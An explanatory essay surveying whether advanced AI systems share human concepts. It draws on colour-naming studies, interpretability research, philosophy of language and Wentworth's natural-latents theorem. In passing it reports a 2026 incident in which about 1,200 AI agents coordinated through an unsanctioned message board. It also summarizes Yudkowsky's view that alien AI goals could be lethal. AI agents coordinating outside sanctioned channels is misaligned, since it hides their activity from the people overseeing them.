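# Should advanced AI share human concepts or divide the world in its own way?

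## What it means for an AI to share human concepts

A concept is a way of grouping things, which a mind or a model uses to predict, reason or act. "Mushroom", "debt" and "left-handed" are all concepts. Every concept has a boundary between what falls under it and what does not, which may be sharp (even numbers) or blurred (tall people). A person's ontology is the whole set of kinds, objects and variables they use to describe the world.

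AI systems group things too. A spam filter separates spam from other mail, and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has many groupings it learned from text. Most of them came from training without anyone writing them down. Ordinary training rewards right answers regardless of the groupings used to reach them, so an AI system's groupings may or may not match the ones people use. Researchers disagree about whether they should. One reason to want them to match is that people give AI systems instructions in human words. But some systems outperform every person at their task, perhaps partly by using groupings that no person uses.

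### Two good ways to divide blue

English and Russian speakers divide blue differently, and neither group is mistaken about colour. English has one basic word for blue, while Russian has *siniy* for darker blues and *goluboy* for lighter ones, and no single word that covers both. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, remark that the title of their paper has no adequate Russian translation. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, list Italian, Greek, Turkish, Japanese and Thai among the other languages with two basic blues.

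Russian speakers have to distinguish light blue (*goluboy*) from dark blue (*siniy*) whenever they name a blue thing, but English speakers can make the same distinction when asked. Winawer and colleagues showed both groups twenty blue squares running from light to dark. Russian speakers sorted them into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and English speakers sorted them into light blue and dark blue. The border fell on average at position 8.7 for the Russian speakers and 8.6 for the English speakers.

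The evidence that this habit changes what people see is weak. In the 2007 experiment, Russian speakers told two similar blues apart about a tenth of a second faster when the pair straddled the border between *siniy* and *goluboy*, while English speakers were no faster. Martinovic and colleagues repeated the task with more trials for each pair of colours and did not find this advantage. They also found that Russian speakers shifted the border towards lighter shades when shown more light squares than dark ones.

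Two classifications can both be good because a vocabulary has to trade precision against simplicity. More colour words let speakers specify a shade more exactly, but they make the system more complex. For each level of complexity, one can calculate the least information that any set of colour words could lose. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* repeats such a calculation for the World Colour Survey, a collection of colour-naming data from many languages, and finds that real languages cluster near the limit, mostly towards the simpler end. Many different systems are therefore near-optimal, while many others are more complicated than they need to be for the information they carry. Colour may leave unusual room for choice because shades run into one another without gaps, whereas animals and chemical elements leave less.

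### What a neural network has inside

An artificial neural network receives a word or a picture as a list of numbers. Each layer turns that list into a new one, and the last list gives the output. The numbers in between are the network's activations, and the pattern of activations that encodes a particular input or concept is its representation. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) expect that the patterns for "bicycle" and "unicycle" should resemble each other more than the patterns for "bicycle" and "giraffe" do. Researchers can check this by treating each pattern as a point in a space with many dimensions and measuring how close the points are, which lets them study concepts as geometry.

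A feature is a component of this activity that tracks some property. Often it is a direction in the space, and the further the activity lies along it, the more strongly the property is present. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, cite a direction for refusing requests. When researchers removed it from a language model's activity, the model refused much less, and when they added it, the model refused more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network uses the feature. Some features have other shapes, such as the circles formed by weekdays and months.

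A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe a well-known finding from child psychology that illustrates this. A young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, narrow one will still believe that the tall glass holds more. An adult has one more latent variable, volume, which explains why equal amounts can reach different heights. The researchers add that the child and the adult might find it hard to agree on a fair division of juice.

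Latent variables also save effort by summarizing many details in a few numbers. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. Describing it atom by atom would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a handful describing its shape and rotation are enough to predict how it will affect other things. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world's structure leads many kinds of mind to roughly the same summaries.

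### Four things that "sharing" can mean

People who disagree about whether AI shares human concepts may be applying different tests.

One test is to show a person and a machine the same examples, ask which ones fall under the concept, and count how often they give **the same verdicts**. This needs only the machine's outputs, but it measures agreement with people, which is different from accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, scores answers to silhouettes against both the true object and the most common answer of ten human observers, and the two scores differ. The result also depends on the cases chosen. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Its verdicts would look perfect on any set of pictures where every wolf stands in snow and nothing else does.

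An AI can also share human concepts by making **the same similarity judgements** as people. To test this, researchers ask how alike two things are, for many pairs, and compare the overall pattern of answers. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* by Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the similarity of colours, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also chose among fifteen names for each of 330 colour samples. Its agreement with English speakers was 0.59, on a scale where separate groups of people reached 0.73 to 0.75 with each other. The 0.84 and the 0.59 are on different scales, so they can't be compared. Turquoise was GPT-4's main name for 46 of the samples, but people's main name for only 15. In Russian, the model separated *siniy* from *goluboy*, with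 18 and 33 samples against 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. GPT-4 had the right categories and roughly the right sense of which colours are close, but it put some of the borders between categories in different places.

Researchers can also compute similarities from a model's activations instead of asking it for ratings. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. It reports that most vision models in one comparison matched people poorly at first, but much better after researchers fitted a simple mathematical map from the model's space to the human one. However, *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) shows that fitting models to human judgements also makes quite different models look like each other, so some of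 the agreement comes from the fitting.

A stricter requirement is that the system reach its verdicts using **the same internal variables** as people. Two systems can agree on verdicts and still differ greatly in the variables they use. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from conventional training, which adjusts a network step by step towards a fixed target.

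The two networks produce the same output everywhere, but their internal structures are very different. Drawing each neuron's activity as a picture shows that the evolved network comes close to having one component for each aspect of the skull, while the conventionally trained one splits the same job among disconnected pieces that interfere with each other. When the researchers varied the strengths of single connections, the evolved network was far better at changing one underlying aspect of the image at a time. No test of outputs on the original task could have distinguished the two. These are toy networks, and the example doesn't show how often large models behave like this.

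It is also hard to say whether two systems have the same internal variables, because the answer can depend on the level of detail at which they are compared. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks learn clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2, by two distinct methods, one of which turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped together all the neurons that serve one representation and studied the shape they form as a whole. At that level, they found that both kinds of network use equivalent representations and the same algorithm.

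The most lenient test is **translatability**, which allows the concepts to differ as long as each side can explain its own to the other. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, with some concepts that only people have and some that only machines have. How hard it is to explain a concept depends on what the two sides already have in common. In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) notes that a few examples are usually enough to teach someone what an avocado is, whereas explaining "horse" to people who have never encountered one takes anatomy, behaviour and comparisons with other animals.

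A person and an AI system can use the same word and mean different things by it. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks an AI system to make a poster more appealing for a five-year-old. The person has bold shapes and less text in mind, but the system returns bright colours and cartoons. Both readings are reasonable, and a sentence or two of correction would resolve the difference. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's small Gemma model an invented word that calls for one-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, the model gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then reduced the average length of its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the same word reduced the median from 37 sentences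 to 4. No English speaker would have guessed that "lack" has this effect, but one line is enough to explain it to them.

### Unfamiliar and untranslatable concepts

The word "lack" was odd, but the concept it named, brevity, is one everyone has. A machine may also have concepts that no person has yet. Some of these are unfamiliar, meaning people could learn them. Others might be untranslatable, meaning no usable description or teaching would convey them. Writers often call both kinds "alien", which causes confusion. For example, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use "alien, but learnable" for chess ideas that grandmasters learned from a machine, which are unfamiliar in this sense.

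Pierucci and colleagues draw much the same line, between scientific ideas that people were unlikely to come up with but can understand once someone states them, and distinctions inside a model for which people have no adequate concept. The word "usable" in the definition matters because a real network has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could describe any distinction it makes by listing the states on each side. Such a list could be far too long for anyone to read or learn from.

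Researchers could experiment on an AI's concept even if they couldn't translate it into human terms. They could find where it is represented in the network, measure when it is active and alter it to change the model's behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that such concepts may arise in artificial sensing. An electronic nose records a chemical as the combined response of an array of gas sensors over time, and a network that learns from those recordings may sort smells by distinctions that people can neither sense nor describe briefly.

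AI systems may have concepts that cannot be translated into human terms, but this has not been shown. It would be hard to confirm, since someone may later find a way to teach a concept that nobody has yet managed to translate. It is no safer to conclude that there are no such concepts, because most methods for looking inside models start from a property that people can already name and would tend to miss untranslatable concepts even if there were many.

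### Three answers

Rane and colleagues argue that people cannot align an AI system's values with their own until they and the system share the concepts in which those values are stated. They call this first step "concept alignment". A rule about pedestrians, for example, protects only the people the system counts as pedestrians. Rane and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk, a case its concept of a pedestrian did not cover. Anyone who holds this view must still decide whether the system only has to classify cases as people do or whether its internal variables must also match human concepts.

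Others would **require translatability**. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide the world differently, and they expect the gap to widen as machines become more capable. They argue that people should coin words for the machine's concepts and teach the machine human ones. This is attractive because people could keep their understanding and control without making the system give up a concept that works.

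The remaining answer is to **let the system form its own concepts and check its results**. Human concepts may hold a system back on the tasks where people most want its help, and people can often judge an outcome without knowing how the system sorted the world to reach it. Even Rane and colleagues grant that unhuman solutions may be highly desirable in discovery. They cite AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players with a move he said no human would have made. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) presents a milder version, in which agents that act together in a shared environment need their representations to agree only enough that the remaining differences don't affect what they do together.

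## Philosophical arguments about concepts people could not grasp

If people could learn every concept an advanced AI system would need, requiring its concepts to be translatable would do little to limit the system. The requirement would be more limiting if some tasks call for untranslatable concepts. Two older philosophical debates bear on this. One is about whether the world itself favours some groupings over others, and the other is about whether a way of thinking could be impossible to translate.

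### Does the world favour some groupings?

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that we should divide things into kinds at their natural joints, and not splinter the parts as a bad butcher does. The comparison implies that the world already has divisions and that some classifications follow them better than others.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show that anyone who learns from experience has to favour some groupings over others. In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund explains that a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first generalization implies that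 emeralds first observed after the chosen time will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, but Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" covers things that are blue and observed before that time, or green and not observed before it. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the time to define "green", as "grue if observed before the time, and otherwise bleen".

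Evidence alone therefore can't tell a learner which groupings to use. Goodman thought people choose by habit, trusting the words that have served them in past predictions. W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) appeals to evolution instead. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing, so the survivors' sense of similarity is fairly reliable. Quine also thought science moves beyond this inherited sense. Colour helps an animal find food but matters little in physics, and zoologists no longer group whales with fish. A neural network gets its starting preferences from its architecture and training. If Quine was right, there is some reason to expect it to group everyday objects as people do, but less reason to expect this for subatomic particles.

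Theodore Sider defends a strong version of Plato's view that concepts should divide the world at its natural joints in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He imagines a universe full of fluid, half of it red and half blue, whose inhabitants divide it along a plane that cuts across both colours. They have a word for each side of their plane, and everything they say with those words is true. Sider thinks they still get something wrong, because they have the wrong concepts. His argument supports AI systems and people ending up with the same concepts only if human concepts already follow the joints. If they don't, a system that described the world better than people do would move away from human concepts.

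John Dupré, a British philosopher of biology, argues in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that there are many equally real ways to divide things up, and that the right one depends on the purpose. One of his examples is the lily family, in which botanists of the time included onions and garlic. A cook has good reasons to sort these plants differently, and neither the cook nor the botanist is mistaken. On this view, an AI system's concepts should match ours where its purposes do. Elsewhere they might differ a great deal, but people might still be able to understand them. A cook can learn botany, for example, and "grue" can be defined in one sentence.

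### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) is the best-known argument that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. His targets included Thomas Kuhn, who held that rival scientific theories can be incommensurable. Davidson asked what could show that creatures had a language nobody could translate. Treating their noises as language means assuming they are about something, and working out what they are about is already translation. If every attempt fails, he argued, that is as much evidence that the noises are not language as that they are a language nobody can translate.

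Davidson argued against the answer that the creatures' scheme is different but still fits the facts. Sentences that fit the facts are just true sentences, he said, so this answer means that the creatures have a large body of truths that nobody can translate. He thought people can understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by translating it into a language they know. If so, the answer has no clear meaning.

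Davidson treated partial failures of translation differently. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats.) The friend may have misjudged the position of a mast, or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. To decide, the listener has to assume most of the friend's other beliefs about boats are true and ask which reading makes better sense of the remark. Davidson concluded that people can make sense of such differences only against a background of broad agreement, and that there may be no clear answer to whether two people differ in their concepts or their opinions.

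Davidson's argument about total failure of translation is fairly persuasive, but such failure is unlikely with AI systems that learn from human text. A more realistic worry, which his argument does not rule out, is a system that shares thousands of concepts with people but also has a few that nobody can translate.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, make two objections to the idea that interpreters can always produce a translation. First, people might see that a system was sorting objects intelligently and still find that none of their own categories sorted them the same way. Second, Davidson's method requires beliefs, desires or rational actions to work with, and an AI system may have none. They had in mind systems like GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that only produced text. The second objection is weaker for recent agents. Pierucci and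 colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate their work and share discoveries. It is hard to describe that behaviour without attributing goals to the agents, and Davidson's method can start from goals.

People who study a neural network can also look inside it, which Davidson's imagined interpreters could not do with their speakers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must correlate with the property. Removing the information must make the model worse at its task, and inserting it where it doesn't belong must make the model treat inputs that lack the property as if they had it. These conditions don't require the network to speak, but they assume that researchers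 can tell which inputs have the property. For a concept that nobody can describe, researchers would have to rely on a measuring device or a long list of examples.

### How strange an AI's meanings could be

Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and other data, and finds a crucial factor. It identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of this factor. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, which people would only have to name. It could also cut across categories like "disease" and "violence", so that people would not even know what kind of thing to look for.

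This factor is still a category, which some things fall under and others don't. People might learn it from examples or find a category of their own that comes close. They would have less to help them understand a map-making system that kept redesigning its own methods. Its maps might merge spatial, temporal and political relations and use symbols that mean nothing on their own. Eventually, people might no longer recognize them as maps.

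Philosophers have usually tested ideas about foreign minds on animals or fictional creatures. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Cappelen and Dever are more optimistic about understanding the lion, which resembles people in many relevant ways, than about understanding the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals. AI is in some ways stranger than a lion, because it plausibly has no appetites or fears and no direct control of a body. But people build AI systems to be useful and train them to recognize things that matter to people, such as stop signs and malignant tumours. Cappelen and Dever conclude that these systems are "fundamentally different, but not alien".

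They suggest two ways of dealing with a concept that has no translation. One is to find a human concept that does a similar job. "I am in pain" is a workable substitute for "ouch", even though it reports pain rather than expressing it. The same approach might work for a rule like Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being. Nobody could state that rule directly to a system with no concept of injury, but its designers could look for a concept the system does have that depends on the same facts about human flourishing.

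The other way is to adopt the concept by coining a word for it, which is difficult. Suppose people decide that "gloobish" means "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". They now have a label but understand the feature no better than before, just as someone who knows no Greek could decide that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means and still not understand the opening. For "gloobish" to have the system's own meaning, people would probably need to know what gives the system's signals their meaning, and philosophers still disagree about what gives human words their meaning.

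Eklund thinks the mystery factor is a fairly tame case. A word for it would be a predicate, a term that is true of some things and false of others. It might be so much like "grue" that people could not learn it in practice, but it would still have a familiar function. He reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure. One such language might have no names or predicates and build its sentences from parts with other functions. Another might have nothing that counts as true or false, and its messages would instead, for example, set limits on the probabilities a listener may assign.

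Davidson held that nobody can understand how any sentence works without understanding predication. Eklund replies that this claim seems to rest only on familiar languages. He also warns that a language may look alien without being alien. If "Socrates Plato" meant that Socrates is identical to Plato, the sentence would contain only names, but anyone could translate it. Conversely, AI's English looks ordinary, but its sentences might have a different underlying structure if people rely on inborn mechanisms for language while networks learn by general-purpose methods.

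Eklund calls this a speculation that faces many problems. He finds less reason to expect a human-like structure in a language that AI systems developed on their own. Some experimental work supports this. Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which agents trained together on a shared task invented codes that let them perform it almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. A message's meaning did not come from combining the meanings of its parts.

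In *Alien Structure* (2024), Eklund adds that an alien language might describe reality better than any human one. People would then be unable to describe nature's joints, as Plato called them. Eklund is confident that such languages are possible mainly because he has found no good argument against them. That is a reasonable basis for thinking they are possible, but it gives little reason to think that any existing system uses one.

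### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues use a result from set theory to argue that a network could make more distinctions than people could ever describe. The network's state at one point in its computation is a list of numbers, and they define a property as any set of such states. The states in which the network represents Paris would form one such set, but most sets are arbitrary collections.

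A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. One could write all possible descriptions in a numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members fit in such a list. Each description picks out at most one property, so the describable properties are countable too.

The properties as a whole are not countable if the network has infinitely many possible states, which it would if its activations could take any value in a range. To prove this by Georg Cantor's method, suppose someone offers a numbered list of all the properties. Pick a different state for each number, and define a new property that state 1 has exactly if it lacks property 1, that state 2 has exactly if it lacks property 2, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list, so the list was incomplete. Since the describable properties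 do fit in a list, some properties have no finite description.

This does not produce a property that is permanently beyond description. Given a list of everything one language can describe, people could describe the missing property in a richer language by explaining how to construct it. In a real network, people could describe any property by listing the states that have it, so the only obstacle is length. A network with *N* possible states has 2^*N* properties. For forty units that are each on or off, *N* is about 1.1 trillion, and almost every property would take about 1.1 trillion bits to specify, or roughly 137 gigabytes.

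The argument tells us little about AI in particular. A ruler also has uncountably many sets of points, and nobody thinks that rulers have untranslatable concepts. Cappelen and Dever make a related point about someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because of where its quartz crystals lie. A feature can give a thing meaning only if it is the kind of feature that could explain how the thing does what meanings do.

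Like the rock's crystals, nearly all the properties the proof covers play no part in any computation. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They count a structure as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the model does, and they call it "an empirical question" whether models have untranslatable representations. They also expect considerable overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mostly from human writing. The proof shows that a human description isn't guaranteed for every possible distinction, but it gives no reason to think that training would select the distinctions without one.

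### Would more capable systems need stranger concepts?

The argument from capability is meant to supply that reason. People have a few senses, see a limited amount of data and can keep only a handful of things in mind at once, so they need simple groupings. A system without those limits could use groupings that combine hundreds of measurements. If these groupings improved its predictions, training would reward them.

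How much an advanced AI's concepts would differ from ours probably depends on the subject. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship essay from the University of Chicago, argues that a more capable system is unlikely to find a better way to pick out dogs than the features people already use. But in physics and mathematics, people keep replacing their own concepts, and a more capable system would probably continue to do so. The essay also argues that new concepts will appear wherever a system takes up new activities, much as nobody needed the concept of a pawn before chess. New concepts take computation to develop and may take more to use, as quantum mechanics would for calculating a cannonball's path. But an advanced concept can make a hard problem easy, and the extra computation matters less as systems become more capable.

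The evidence from other senses is mixed. Networks that learn from artificial sensors, such as the electronic nose, might draw distinctions that people can't perceive, but an example from Pierucci and colleagues suggests more agreement. A network that learned to arrange molecules by how they smell to people also predicted how distantly related animals respond to them, in their receptors, brains and behaviour.

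Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, has expected AI models to share human concepts at some levels of ability and diverge from them at others. According to Hubinger's interpretation of his thinking at the time, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Concepts become clearer as models improve further, and Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until about human level, after which models would become harder to interpret again as they moved on to concepts that were still crisp but "quite alien". Hubinger suspects that this final drop in interpretability comes from assuming an unaided human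 overseer, and that people with enough help from AI might avoid it.

A larger mind might also combine familiar concepts at greater length. A concept can be new and still translatable, since anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what a mermaid is. Pierucci and colleagues grant this and look for harder cases. They imagine a feature in a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all of these, but the model might be using a more precise concept. A longer description might still supply the missing precision.

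Mathematics offers a real example of very long combinations of familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents produced it, exchanging millions of messages. The solution came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. New concepts in Lean are defined using earlier ones, so a patient reader could trace each of them back to familiar ideas, but might still not see why anyone would want those definitions.

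Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the optimistic view as a conjecture that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and impossible for people to understand, even with plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. They model it on the universality of computers, the principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind that can explain things well enough can similarly understand any other mind of the same class. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true and leave others to define the classes, but they argue that their field can succeed only if a weak version holds, covering most of what matters in a model's behaviour.

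The comparison with computers is limited, because a person can simulate something without understanding it. With enough paper, someone could work through every multiplication in a neural network and still have no idea why it gave its answer. A concept that takes a million pages to explain is also untranslatable in practice, even if every page is in plain English.

Much therefore depends on whether a very long concept can be divided into parts that make sense separately. Hubinger reports Olah's view that a network might translate into code as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and still be understandable. Programmers can understand the kernel because its developers divided it into parts that people can learn one at a time. Training does not always produce such parts, as the conventionally trained skull network of Kumar and colleagues shows.

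## The mathematics of when concepts must agree

Even if untranslatable concepts are possible, there is some reason to expect that a capable AI system would mostly form familiar ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world's structure leads many kinds of mind to roughly the same summaries. *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum that hosts much of this debate, adds that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. John Wentworth, the AI safety researcher who proposed the hypothesis, argues that a short summary must often be enough to predict a thing's effects at a distance, because otherwise science could not work the way it does.

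The hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the world leads every sufficiently capable mind to one set of concepts. In the weak form, the world makes only a limited set of concepts useful, and minds with different needs may choose different ones from that set. The weak form allows an AI system to have concepts that no person has, but it rules out an endless variety of equally good alternatives.

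### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects much less agreement. Item 33 of his "List of Lethalities" (2022), which gives reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly, begins "The AI does not think like you do" and calls the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking, both because nobody could read its numbers and because whatever lay behind them would probably not translate well into human thought.

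In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looks for the smallest change to his beliefs that would make him as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. He concludes that he would have to give up the natural abstraction hypothesis, because if it is false, people can't reliably state a goal in terms the AI uses. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%.

Wentworth illustrates the worry with an imaginary AI that models the world as quantum fields. Its model would contain people, and the AI could predict everything they say and do without ever needing the concept of a person. Some readers doubted that this would matter, because such a system could answer questions about human concepts by predicting what people would say. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, replied that the system's own goals would still be defined in its own terms.

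Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is more moderate than item 33. He would not be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more disagreement over concepts about what the AI can do, and most over "reflective" concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. An AI for which nothing takes effort might not have that concept and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

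It isn't always obvious which concepts are reflective. One reader listed "marriage" with "apple" and "gluon" as non-reflective, but another disagreed. After an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say two people were never married, while someone else would say they were. Wentworth and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about electrons and still disagree about most of the concepts people care about.

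### Natural latents

Two models can make the same predictions with different internal variables, as the two networks that drew the same skull did. Psychologists ran into a version of this problem in factor analysis, which explains people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors, such as verbal ability. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats factor analysis as a minimal version of a neural network that learns to generate data. Even when researchers know how many factors there are and have chosen how to orient them, the data do not fully determine the factors' values.

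Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's latent variable must be computable from another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be readings from two different places, and they assign the same probability to every combination of readings. But they explain the readings with different latent variables, which may have nothing obvious in common. Alice wants to be sure that her variable can be computed from Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

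The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable Λ has **mediation** if it explains all the dependence between the parts:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

With more than two parts, the right-hand side is the product of P[Xⱼ | Λ] over all of them. For example, if someone doesn't know how a weighted die is weighted, several early sixes make later sixes more likely for them, but once they know the weighting, the early rolls give no further information about the later ones.

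A latent variable has **redundancy** if each part is enough to recover it alone:

H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for every part j

Here H, measured in bits, is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing part Xⱼ. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If ε is zero, each part reveals Λ exactly. A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because each patch shows it.

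A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. Any moderately large chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant across chunks. Because the molecules move chaotically, someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one. Temperature therefore also mediates between the chunks.

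Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any variable with mediation determines any variable with redundancy. Roughly, the mediating variable contains all the information the two parts share. The redundant variable can be worked out from either part alone, so it is part of that shared information, and the mediating variable must determine it.

The proof is short when both properties hold exactly. If one person calculates the redundant variable from X₁ and another calculates it from X₂, they always get the same answer. Given the value of the mediating variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. But independent answers are certain to match only if just one answer is possible. Each value of the mediating variable therefore determines the value of the redundant one.

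The theorem also holds approximately. The remaining uncertainty about the redundant variable is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always has the same majority. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side.

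A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the majority is in real doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which is about 6% of the possibilities. In those cases there is about one bit of uncertainty, so the average over all possibilities is 0.06 bits.

By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. A more careful count halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. But the majority side is not a natural latent, because a coin that favours heads may do so slightly or strongly, and each batch gives evidence of how strongly. The bias is much closer to being a natural latent, because both batches give nearly the same estimate of it.

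If Alice's variable is a natural latent, then by the theorem Bob's variable determines it. A natural latent is redundant, and Bob's variable mediates because the setup requires each agent's latent variable to explain all the dependence between the parts.

Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. He could also use X₂. Alice's variable must be computable from whatever Bob chooses, so it must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy. Her variable must also satisfy mediation, since otherwise she could pick a constant, which anyone can compute but which explains nothing.

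If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each variable determines the other. They then have the same concept under different labels.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee is strongest for translating human concepts into an AI's terms. Suppose Alice describes a gas by its temperature while Bob tracks every molecule. Bob has enough information to work out the temperature, but Alice cannot work out what each molecule is doing from the temperature alone. Similarly, if a human concept is a natural latent, an AI that meets the theorem's conditions has enough information to work it out, but people may still be unable to work out the AI's other concepts.

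Having enough information is also different from being able to use it. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on this research, notes that "determined by" means only that almost no uncertainty remains. The theorem doesn't limit how long the calculation may take, so Bob's variable could be a scrambled version of Alice's that is impractical to unscramble. Similarly, the imaginary quantum-field AI might never compute temperature, even though temperature is computable from its model. The theorem therefore doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about which concepts an AI would actually use.

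The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations in question, though they may disagree about other things. This assumption is a serious limitation for advanced AI. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small differences in prediction. A related version based on the lengths of computer programs handles such differences better. Still, people want advanced AI largely because it may predict some things much better than they can, and the theorem gives the least assurance in those cases.

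Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way, which already takes some agreement about concepts. This resembles Goodman's "grue" problem, where the choice of starting vocabulary affects which generalizations seem natural. The division matters even for temperature, which is a natural latent for chunks that are large and far apart but could not be inferred from a chunk of only a few molecules.

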